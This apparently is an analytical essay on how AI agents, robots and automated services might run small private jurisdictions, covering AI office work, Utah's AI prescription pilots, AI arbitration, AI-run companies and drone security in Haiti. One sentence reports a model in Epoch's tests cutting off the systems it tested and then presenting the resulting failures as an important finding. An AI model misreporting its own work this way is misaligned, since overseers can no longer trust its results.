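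The table leaves out hospitals and higher courts. Americans spend about $15,000 a year per person on health care, or $1.5 billion for a town this size, more than four times the cost of everything in the table. Most of that money passes through insurers and federal programs, but residents of a new jurisdiction would still have to cover the cost.

### How well AI does office work

Governments have mostly studied AI assistants that help officials write, rather than AI agents that replace officials. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to about 175 state employees, who reported saving 95 minutes on the days they used it. Both figures are the users' own estimates, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them.

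Britain's Department for Business and Trade published a closer evaluation in 2025. Staff using Copilot wrote summaries faster and better, but they analyzed data in spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes. The evaluation found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. Even if Copilot did save staff 26 minutes a day, that would be about 6% of a working day, and a government saves money only if it can then employ fewer people.

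The AI agents of late 2026 are far more capable than those assistants, so their performance on whole pieces of work is a better guide. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own employees do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements. One model gave the systems it was testing too little room to respond, which left 22% of runs without an answer, and then reported those failures as an important finding. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also tested six models, including these two newer ones, and that none met its standard for an employee.

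Results for freelance work are similar. Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on projects in fields including architecture, design and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of the projects at least as well as the professional. The best model when the benchmark was released did so on 2.5%.

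AI may do better at government paperwork than it did on these tests. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that need judgment, and renewing a business license is very clearly defined. They also removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. AI is taking over such tasks one at a time and improving quickly at the rest.

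Governments also need to be consistent, because two people with the same claim should get the same answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant right on every try, the average fell to 85.8%. The questions are harder for AI than everyday ones, because each group began with a question that some model had already failed. But the gap is still worrying for benefits or permits, where the same application might be refused one day and approved the next.

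About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. That would be a problem for a building department, which has to read plans and photographs, but less so for a tax office. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic and apply the fixed rules while AI reads the documents, which should make the results more consistent.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets AI make some medical decisions that normally require a doctor. Its first such pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and lets AI renew existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Patients pay $4. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI works alone and reviewers sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

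In the fall the state let another company, Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions, though only for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes alone to 500 patients while a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments and may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

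The prices show how cheap routine care could become, but finding out whether it is safe takes a staged review of many cases. If a physician checks 250 renewals and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing 250 good renewals in a row. After 100 clean cases, the rate could be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

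Utah has 3.5 million people and can collect that many quickly. Próspera, with 255 physical residents, could not do so for decades. A small jurisdiction would have to rely on tests from a larger one, much as Gelephu relies on Singapore's licenses, and would then have little advantage in speed. It could instead skip the tests, which might attract companies but would expose its patients to the risks that the tests are meant to detect.

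Utah's pilots also had critics inside the government. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter about the renewal pilot. They strongly recommended suspending it and complained, among other things, about how late they had learned of it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article from a health-law firm. The state replied within a day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and has since approved more pilots. Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents Doctronic reported ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. These ratings come from Doctronic's own comparison of its AI with its supervising doctors, so they are useful but not independent.

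Doctronic and Nolla handle the easy part of medicine. Hospitals account for about a third of American health spending, and the residents of a new town will still need someone to set a broken leg.

### Lessons and disputes

The results of AI teaching depend a lot on how schools use it. In a 2024 World Bank experiment in Nigeria, secondary students used an AI chatbot in teacher-guided after-school English sessions for six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who had not joined. That is a large gain for a short program, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

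*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, tested AI help with math practice on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when nobody had help. Many had just asked the chatbot for the answers. Students who used a version that gave hints did not do worse on the exam.

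Both experiments took place in schools with teachers present, so they provide little evidence about schools without teachers. In a town with 60 children, AI may be most useful for offering more subjects than a small school could otherwise afford. One adult could supervise a room in which one pupil studies physics and another studies French.

Private dispute resolution has moved toward AI more cautiously. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need documents but no witnesses. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. This could make small claims worth pursuing when a lawyer's fee might otherwise exceed the sum at stake.

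It is less clear whether people would accept AI judgment in harder cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had used with 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favored. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. An investor might prefer the AI because it would be more predictable, but a tenant facing eviction might prefer the judges. GPT-4o is an old model now, but people would still disagree about what makes a good judge even with a much better one.

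### The town budget with AI

Suppose AI takes over half of the desk work in the town budget. That is generous for today's models and may be too cautious for those of a few years from now. Suppose also that the AI and the people who check it cost 30% of what the work cost before. The saving on each line is then

*S* = *L* × *d* × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3)

where *L* is the cost of the line and *d* is its share of desk work. For city offices this gives 22 × 0.7 × 0.35, or about $5.4 million. The last column shows the upper limit, in which AI does all the desk work for nothing.

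| Service | Cost, $ million | Saved if AI does half the desk work | Saved if AI does all of it, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| City offices, court and parks | 22 | 5.4 (25%) | 15.4 (70%) |
| Police and fire | 33 | 2.3 (7%) | 6.6 (20%) |
| Streets, vehicles and buildings | 20 | 0.7 (4%) | 2 (10%) |
| Water and sewage | 40 | 1.4 (4%) | 4 (10%) |
| Schools | 240 | 21 (9%) | 60 (25%) |
| Total | 355 | 30.8 (9%) | 88 (25%) |

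City offices become a quarter cheaper to run, but they are a small part of the budget. The cost of streets and water barely changes. The cost of schools depends mainly on how many adults the town wants in the building, which is as much a decision for parents as a technical question. If parents accepted one adult for every 40 children instead of every 20, the savings could be much larger than the table shows.

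Office work takes up a larger share of spending in a very small jurisdiction, which needs a land registry and a set of accounts however few people live there. Under the same assumptions, AI would save the illustrative zone of 5,000 people about $6 million a year, compared with its shortfall of $15 million a year without AI. The zone would break even only if savings were close to the upper limit.

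Some physical costs are also fixed, and AI does not reduce them. Keeping four firefighters on duty day and night takes at least 12 people on the usual American shifts, not counting cover for illness. At $115,000 each, they cost about $1.4 million a year. That is $14 per resident in a town of 100,000 but $2,760 in a town of 500, nearly twice the fee that Gebel proposes for all of a private city's basic services. Many small towns rely on volunteers instead, and a new jurisdiction could probably do the same if its residents stayed long enough to train.

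### Who answers for a mistake

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He won because the case was decided by a body independent of the airline, a British Columbia tribunal, which rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

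States make automated mistakes too, sometimes much bigger ones. Australia's "Robodebt" program compared welfare payments with tax records by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and got a bill. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Legal challenges in the federal court helped end the program after several years, and a royal commission later established who had known what.

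Utah's prescription pilots also have several outside checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The medical board could criticize the pilot in public without risking its contract. A Doctronic doctor's name stays on each prescription, and the company has accepted that it and its doctors are liable, a commentator told Drug Topics (2026). Courts haven't yet decided how far such liability goes, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello noted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), but a patient can take the question to a court that Doctronic doesn't run.

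A private jurisdiction can hold all of these roles itself. Próspera's council both makes and carries out the rules, according to Próspera ZEDE, and disputes go by default to the zone's own arbitration center. The ombudsman is supposed to be independent, but only after a transitional period. A resident who loses a permit through a software error may therefore have to complain to the organization that chose the software, though this doesn't mean that Próspera treats people unfairly.

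AI makes this worse if the operator uses the same model for decisions and appeals. Suppose a permit system gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong. An independent reviewer who catches nine errors in ten leaves 20 uncorrected. A copy of the same model might misread the same documents in the same way and catch only two in ten. That would leave 160 uncorrected, so most people with a good case would lose their appeals, even if appeals were fast and cheap.

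The operator could reduce the problem by letting an outside body hear appeals, as Gebel proposes, and see the records behind each decision. Insurance might also help, because an insurer that has to pay for mistakes has a good reason to look for them. Doctronic, for example, says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. The operator of a private city has less reason to want such scrutiny once residents have bought homes there, so investors and early residents would do well to insist on it at the start.

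### Whether outsiders accept the paperwork

A decision that binds people inside a zone may have no force outside it. Arbitration awards are the easiest decisions to enforce elsewhere. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards with a few exceptions, such as when the losing party had no proper notice or the award offends public policy. A private arbitration center can therefore settle a commercial dispute with an award that a court in Frankfurt will enforce.

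The host state still has some control over arbitration. A foreign court may refuse to enforce an award that the courts of the country where it was made have set aside, and Honduran judges who regard the ZEDEs as void might set aside an award made in Próspera. Companies can avoid this by agreeing that their arbitration legally takes place in London or Singapore, but then English or Singaporean courts supervise it. Fully automated arbitration is also legally uncertain. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a human being, and courts have barely begun to consider whether the New York Convention covers an award that no person made.

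Arbitration also can't settle everything. Many countries reserve divorce, child custody and bankruptcy for their own courts, so a couple divorced by a private city's tribunal might still be legally married in their home country. The Hague convention of 2019 helps people enforce court judgments abroad, but it covers only the courts of states that have joined. A private tribunal would qualify only if its host state made it part of the national court system. Dubai could do this for its financial center because Dubai's ruler appoints the judges.

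Licenses are less widely recognized than arbitration awards, because no general treaty obliges other jurisdictions to accept them. A doctor can't practice in Ohio on a license from a private zone, and a pharmacy in Berlin has no duty to fill a prescription from the zone's AI. Even Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

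Private credentials can earn acceptance, though usually slowly. A private foundation in Geneva created the International Baccalaureate in 1968, and universities around the world now accept its diploma. Lloyd's Register, which started in a London coffee house in 1760, inspects ships on behalf of many governments. Both had decades to show that their standards were reliable, and neither tried to replace a state. A new jurisdiction could use established credentials like these instead of waiting to build its own reputation. If an AI-taught pupil in Próspera, on Roatán, passes the International Baccalaureate, a university in Toronto can admit her without judging Próspera's legal status.

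## Can AI agents and robots replace the workers a small jurisdiction lacks?

AI agents can do much of the office work that a small jurisdiction struggles to hire people for. Robots are far behind on physical work, so a settlement of a few hundred people would still need dozens of cooks, builders and carers on site. The settlement would also depend on a few AI and chip companies, and keeping its own copy of a model would only partly reduce that dependence.

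### Why nobody wants to move first

A new city has to attract employers and workers at the same time. A company won't open where there is nobody to hire, and few people will move to a place with only one employer. Pueyo compares this to a taxi app, which riders delete if they see no drivers and drivers delete if they get no riders. Uber got around the problem by paying drivers to be available before it launched in a city. A city's founder can offer subsidies too, but moving a family is a much bigger commitment than driving for an evening.

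Pueyo considers jobs by far the most important reason people move to big cities, and advises founders to start with remote workers, who bring their jobs with them. This rules out many potential residents. A couple may need two remote jobs, and young single people also want a place with enough other single people to date. Retirees don't need jobs, but they want good health care nearby.

AI could make a settlement easier to start but harder to grow into a city, because each employer would need fewer workers. Suppose AI agents cut the staff a software company needs from 50 people to five. The founder might persuade four colleagues to move, so the company could open before the place has a labor market. But 20 such companies would employ 100 people instead of 1,000. Anyone who lost a job there would have few others to apply for, and the local shops would have few customers.

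### What a big city adds

People in large cities produce more, and economists have measured by how much. In a survey of the evidence, *Evidence on the Nature and Sources of Agglomeration Economies* (2004), Stuart Rosenthal and William Strange concluded that doubling a city's size raises productivity by roughly 3% to 8%. Economists usually write the relationship as

*y*₁ / *y*₂ = (*N*₁ / *N*₂)^ε

where *y* is output per worker, *N* is population and ε measures the strength of the effect. If ε is 0.05, doubling the population raises output per worker by about 3.5%. A worker in a city of a million would produce about 50% more than the same worker in a settlement of 250. That is a long extrapolation, since the studies cover real cities rather than villages, and some of the measured advantage exists only because skilled people move to big cities.

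*Micro-Foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga, 2004) groups the causes of cities' economic advantages under sharing, matching and learning. People in a city share things that nobody could afford alone, such as an airport or a lawyer who handles only shipping contracts. An AI agent could do a lot of that lawyer's work, but it could not replace the airport.

A large labor market makes it easier to find the right person for a job, a benefit called matching. Agents could help a small company that needs a Japanese translator for two days, or a programmer who knows an obscure language. They do less for a resident who wants a better job, because the employers still aren't there.

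Learning is the hardest to judge. In *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (2017), Jorge De la Roca and Diego Puga followed Spanish workers' pay as they moved between cities. Workers got about half of the pay gain from a big city soon after they arrived. The rest built up over roughly seven years, and they kept much of it when they left. An AI tutor can explain how to price a contract, but it may not replace years of watching good colleagues do it. If it doesn't, ambitious young people would have slower careers in a tiny jurisdiction, even if their first salary were the same.

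### How long and how reliably agents work

An AI agent appeals to a small zone for the same reason as a remote worker in Manila: neither needs a house in the zone. Agents are cheaper and faster at many tasks, but they become less reliable as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research group METR rated each model by the length of the software tasks it could finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The tasks that models could finish 80% of the time were about one-fifth as long.

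Models now often complete jobs of a day or more. But if METR's ratio still holds, an agent that completes half of eight-hour jobs would have an 80% success rate only on jobs of about an hour and a half.

The time agents save depends heavily on how often they fail. If 100 jobs would each take a person eight hours, doing them all without agents would take 800 hours. With an agent, a person spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. If the agent gets 80 jobs right, people spend 50 hours checking and 160 redoing, so the zone saves about three quarters of the labor. If the agent gets only 16 right, close to the best recent score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, people spend 722 hours and save about a tenth. This example leaves out that a failed attempt may contain useful work and that a checker may miss a mistake.

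A settlement of 250 people may also lack anyone qualified to check an agent's work. If no resident understands tax law, for example, nobody will notice when an agent misreads a treaty. But the settlement can hire an outside expert for a few hours, which is much easier than persuading one to move there.

An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, manages the daily operations and hires human employees. In a big city, an agent can find people to do the physical work it can't do itself, but in a zone with few residents it might get no applicants.

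### Robots and driverless cars

Robots do best in places that companies have arranged around them. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots, mostly in its warehouses, yet it still employed about 1.5 million people. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported later that year that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, but this was essentially one task repeated for months. A handyman in a small town, by contrast, might fix a pump, a door and a fridge in one morning, each in a different building.

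Drones already help remote places. The American company Zipline has flown blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016, so a rural hospital can get a rare blood type without keeping it in stock. Drones give a small town access to a big city's supplies, as an airport would, but only for items light enough for a drone to carry. Zipline also needed a government willing to open its airspace.

Driverless cars are the most advanced robots that the public uses, and regulators still restrict them. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*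 (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Supporters of private jurisdictions could reasonably cite this case, because a zone could allow driverless cars on its own roads immediately, and Waymo's record suggests that they would make those roads safer. But the state acted after the cars had made real mistakes, and a zone's operator would need a way to deal with such mistakes too. Most useful trips, such as those to an airport or a hospital, would also continue onto the host state's roads. And a robotaxi company has little reason to map the zone and maintain a fleet there for 250 customers.

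### A zone with 250 residents

To estimate how much of a small place's work AI could do, suppose a zone has 250 residents, including 50 children. Its total population is about the same as Próspera's. The table estimates the jobs needed to keep it running, apart from guards and firefighters. The numbers are illustrative.

| Work | Jobs | Agents could do | Robots might do | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
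| Accounts, permits, IT and customer service | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Teaching | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Clinic | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooking, shops and cleaning | 20 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Building and repairs | 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Power, water and waste | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Driving and deliveries | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 68 | 16 | 5 | 47 |

Agents do about a quarter of the work, mostly office work, and the zone still needs 47 people. Residents who moved there to run software companies probably won't want to lay bricks or clean kitchens. The zone would have to bring in workers from neighboring towns, who live under the host state's law and can cross into the zone only while the host allows it.

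Agents would probably matter more to the zone's companies than to its administration. If 30 residents run businesses that sell software or advice abroad, agents could multiply what they produce without adding patients for the clinic to treat. The income could pay the 47 people. But the zone would also compete with everyone else who can rent the same agents, including people in San Francisco, who have an airport and a large hospital nearby.

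### Depending on AI companies instead of workers

If one AI company supplies all the agents that do a small jurisdiction's clerical work, it can cut them all off at once, whereas human clerks are unlikely to all resign on the same day. In July 2024 OpenAI moved to block access to its models from China and other places where it doesn't offer its services, and developers there had about two weeks to find replacements. A company might drop a small zone for a much less political reason, such as its lawyers not wanting to deal with an operator whose legal status is in dispute.

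A small jurisdiction could run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own machines. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026.

Running such a model locally is affordable too. Suppose a server with eight top AI chips costs $400,000, lasts four years and draws 15 kilowatts with its cooling, about as much as a dozen American homes. At $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price on an island, the electricity costs about $39,000 a year. Adding $100,000 a year for the hardware brings the total to about $140,000. A second server, in case the first fails, would double that to about $280,000 a year, or $1,120 per resident. That is three quarters of Gebel's proposed yearly fee. The two servers would still cost much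 less than 16 office workers at $40,000 each, and the zone's companies could share the expense.

Local models therefore remove the risk that an AI company withdraws its service. The zone would still have to buy chips and replace them every few years. Only a few companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and governments can restrict their sale. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on exports of AI chips to most countries, including Honduras, but a new administration withdrew the rule in May. Orders as small as two servers would have been exempt, so export controls threaten a zone that wants a large data center much more than one that only wants AI for clerical work. A hostile host state could do more damage by holding the servers at customs or cutting the power.

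The zone also depends on outside developers to train new models. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops publishing new ones, and a two-year-old model may still be good at renewing permits. It would be much less useful to a software company whose rivals have the newest agents. A sensible operator would probably rent the best models for the zone's companies and keep a local one for essential services.

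### Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent can negotiate a contract, but in most legal systems it isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to the contract, own property or be sued. A company can do all three, so several jurisdictions are considering letting an agent run one. If the agent orders goods and doesn't pay, the supplier can sue the company.

So far, Próspera mostly offers AI agents a way to register companies. According to Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, an agent can already form a company there from start to finish through the zone's software interface. The zone offers agents "legal personality, not personhood", and the process includes checks on identity, sanctions and who ultimately owns or controls the company. Those checks seem to leave a human somewhere behind each company. Anything beyond company formation is still only a promise. In The Prosperity Press'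 *May in Próspera* (2026), the zone described itself as "exploring" a test program in which agents would also pay taxes and gradually gain more legal standing.

Delaware's plan is much more detailed. The state is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. Under the plan described in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), each AIC would have a single owner, either a person or another company. The owner would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the owner failed to give it enough capital or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law.

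The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow AICs only in a supervised 30-month test program, with each test lasting up to 24 months. Applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down. An AIC must tell customers that it is part of a test and explain how to complain. Its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that much in cash. Fraud normally requires intent, and an AI's intent is hard to prove, so the bill presumes that an agent intended any consequences of its actions that a sensible person would have foreseen.

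How well this protects other people depends on the minimum amount, which the secretary of state would set. Suppose it is $100,000 and an AIC causes $2 million of damage. If the AIC has no other assets or insurance and the owner followed the rules, the victims might recover 5% of their losses. Ordinary limited liability creates the same problem, but agents could make it worse because one owner could start hundreds of small companies without finding a manager for each.

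Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will do business anyway, and that without a legal home in the United States they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it and Delaware would collect the fees. Their argument also applies only to owners willing to accept supervision, because someone who wants to avoid every court has little reason to join a program that requires a working off switch.

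The bill would keep many records from the public, and applicants could not appeal the supervising committee's decisions. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on October 26 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects the legislature to take it up in 2027.

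Argentina's government has made the boldest claims. At the end of May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law, which doesn't provide for a company without people, according to El Cronista. The bill would let companies operate through algorithms or AI agents without employees if they put the word "Automated" in their names, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. President Javier Milei went further, saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", according to Futurism. The Next Web (2026) questions whether that ambition is compatible with the bill's own liability provisions.

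Critics focused on who would pay for harm. One AI specialist called the plan "programmed impunity" because people would take the profits while machines took the blame (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*). Senators raised liability, money laundering and jobs at a June hearing, which ended without a committee report (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The governing party revived the stalled bill on August 11 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Specialists were still giving the committee conflicting advice that month (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). A separate bill in the lower house also covers automated companies but includes rules on identifying the real owners and on human responsibility (Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción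 Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*).

| | Próspera | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | A private zone | A US state | A national government |
| What an agent could do | Form a company | Manage a company in a supervised test | Run a company without employees |
| Status | Company formation open, the rest promised | Draft, not introduced by November 19, 2026 | Bill in committee in August 2026 |

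Two of the three plans come from states, which weakens the claim that only private jurisdictions will try new rules for AI. *Nodes Digest #18*, by nsnodes, a newsletter writer sympathetic to network states, makes a similar observation about Argentina and warns of companies with hard-to-audit code and very little capital. Próspera moved faster, as its supporters would expect, but it opened the easy part, while Delaware has had to work out who pays when an agent causes harm. Delaware also has a respected business court and a registry whose legality nobody disputes.

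A company run by agents would do little for a new city's shortage of people, because it brings no employees to rent homes or send children to school, but it could pay fees. Companies based in Delaware pay the state more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, according to Spotlight Delaware, or roughly $900 per company. At that rate, Próspera's 483 registered companies would pay about $435,000 a year, enough to cover salaries of $40,000 for around ten of the 47 people in the example.

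## Can AI-based security protect a private jurisdiction?

AI can help a private jurisdiction deal with thieves and intruders, although guards who can arrest people seem to matter more than cameras or drones. Armed drones can drive gangs out of a district, but in Haiti they have also killed bystanders, and some gangs have returned. None of this technology would protect a private jurisdiction from its host state for long, because a state can close a small jurisdiction without attacking it.

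### Keeping order inside

Private guards can reduce crime, at least for a while. *'Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence'* (Ariel, Bland and Sutherland, 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned extra patrols by unarmed, uniformed guards to some train stations in south-west England and kept patrols as usual at others. Over six months, guards visited the chosen stations 41% more often than the others, and victims there reported 16% fewer crimes.

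A longer study was less encouraging. In 2013 residents of Lower Rockridge, a neighborhood in Oakland, California, raised money for unarmed patrols after an armed robbery. One or two guards patrolled for 35 to 45 hours a week, told to watch and call the police. Fabbri and Klick (2021), in *The Ineffectiveness of ‘Observe and Report’ Patrols on Crime*, compared the area with a weighted mix of other Oakland districts whose earlier crime rates had followed a similar path. Crime fell at first, but the drop disappeared within six months. Fabbri and Klick suggest that criminals learned the guards could do no more than any resident with a phone. The English trial lasted only six months, so it can't show whether the drop in crime would have continued.

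Private guards deter crime better when they have police powers. *Private Security and Deterrence*, a handbook chapter, finds that private police on college campuses deter crime about as well as public police. But campus police get their power of arrest from the state, and Fabbri and Klick note that they cost about as much as public police because they need similar training.

That cost is hard for a small place to bear. Keeping one officer on duty day and night takes about five officers. Fabbri and Klick cite a full-cost estimate of $130,000 a year for an American police officer, so five would cost $650,000. That is $130 per resident in a zone of 5,000 people but $2,600 in a zone of 250, well above the $1,500 that Gebel wants to charge for all basic services. Keeping an unarmed guard on duty day and night at $15 an hour would cost the smaller zone about $525 per resident.

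Cameras are cheaper, and AI could make them more useful. A review of 76 studies found that video surveillance cut crime by 13% on average, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). The effect was largest in car parks, and actively monitored cameras worked better than those that only recorded. AI can watch every camera all the time, which no small zone could pay people to do. It also raises false alarms. If each of 200 cameras gives one false alarm every ten days, guards have to check 20 a day and may soon stop taking them seriously.

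Police drones mainly save time. In a study from the University of South Carolina, drones reached the scene before patrol officers nearly 74% of the time when dispatchers sent both. In 19.5% of drone flights, the pilot decided that no officer needed to go. A busy city might therefore manage with fewer officers. But a zone of 250 people gets so few calls that its one officer on duty is already idle most of the time, and it would still need that officer for the remaining emergencies.

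It is not known whether drones reduce crime. A critical review from UC Berkeley, which the City of Berkeley published in February 2026, found no peer-reviewed study showing that they do. It also cited San Francisco data in which the share of cases solved rose less for crimes that drones often attended than for a comparison group. In *Trial Phoenix*, Coles (2026) registered a San Francisco study that compares calls with a drone, calls without one in the same district, and similar calls in another district. The last group matters because dispatchers may send drones to calls where they expect drones to help.

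Unlike an open neighborhood, a private zone can control who comes in. Face recognition at a gate and good locks might prevent much of the theft that patrols are supposed to deter. But the host country's criminal law still applies, so guards who catch a violent resident have to hand that person over to the host's police, who may be slow to come if the zone and the government are on bad terms.

### Armed drones in Haiti

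A zone in a country with strong gangs or rebels may need more than guards and cameras. The clearest evidence on what private contractors with armed drones can do comes from Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Since March 2025, a government task force has attacked the gangs with small explosive drones, which pilots fly using live video in a headset until the drones blow up.

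The task force includes contractors from Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater. Vectus would send nearly 200 people under a one-year deal, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Prince described a ten-year deal that would later give the company a role in collecting import taxes at the Dominican border, according to SOFX, a military news site. A private company that both fights and collects taxes would closely resemble one of Tilly's early rulers, although Vectus works for a government.

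Between March 2025 and January 2026, drone strikes in Haiti killed 1,243 people, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Reuters reported in Chronicle.lu (2026). The deadliest strike killed 57. Attacks roughly doubled, from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) puts the average at almost nine deaths per strike. In Ukraine, a similar drone usually kills one person. Il Post says this is because drones in Ukraine often hit empty ground, while those in Haiti hit crowded neighborhoods.

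The United Nations office in Haiti, BINUH, counted 1,149 deaths from operations against gangs in the first three months of 2026, according to its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026). Ground operations accounted for 626 of these deaths, which leaves 523 from drone strikes. BINUH classed 41 of the people killed by drones (about 8%) as residents with no link to a gang, compared with 155 of those killed on the ground (about 25%). On these figures, the drone strikes were less indiscriminate than the ground operations by police and soldiers. But the percentages depend on someone deciding afterwards whether each dead person belonged to a gang, and BINUH had received no information that the authorities were investigating any of the deaths.

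The drones did help push gangs back. Early in 2026, gangs left several districts of the capital, and a maternity ward, some schools and a market partly or fully reopened. A cleric told Il Post that drones also helped the police capture a hilltop checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the city. The cleric was skeptical of the wider campaign because there were too few police and soldiers to hold the districts they had taken.

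Later reports support that view. Gang members gradually returned to Bel Air and La Saline, two of the districts that security forces had cleared, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a UN News report on the third quarter. Two attacks in Kenscoff in July and August killed at least 105 people. The table combines the third-quarter report with the first-quarter report and BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), which covers the second quarter.

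| Haiti in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed in gang violence, reprisals and security operations | 1,642 | 1,408 | 1,167 |
| People kidnapped for ransom | 57 | 81 | 137 |
| People without gang links killed or injured by explosive drones | 69 | 9 | 14 |

Killings fell by 29% over the period, while kidnappings more than doubled. Neither trend can be attributed to the drones alone, because ground operations continued and rival gangs fought each other. El Salvador has since sent soldiers with their own explosive drones, and three of the soldiers died in an accident with one, Il Post reported.

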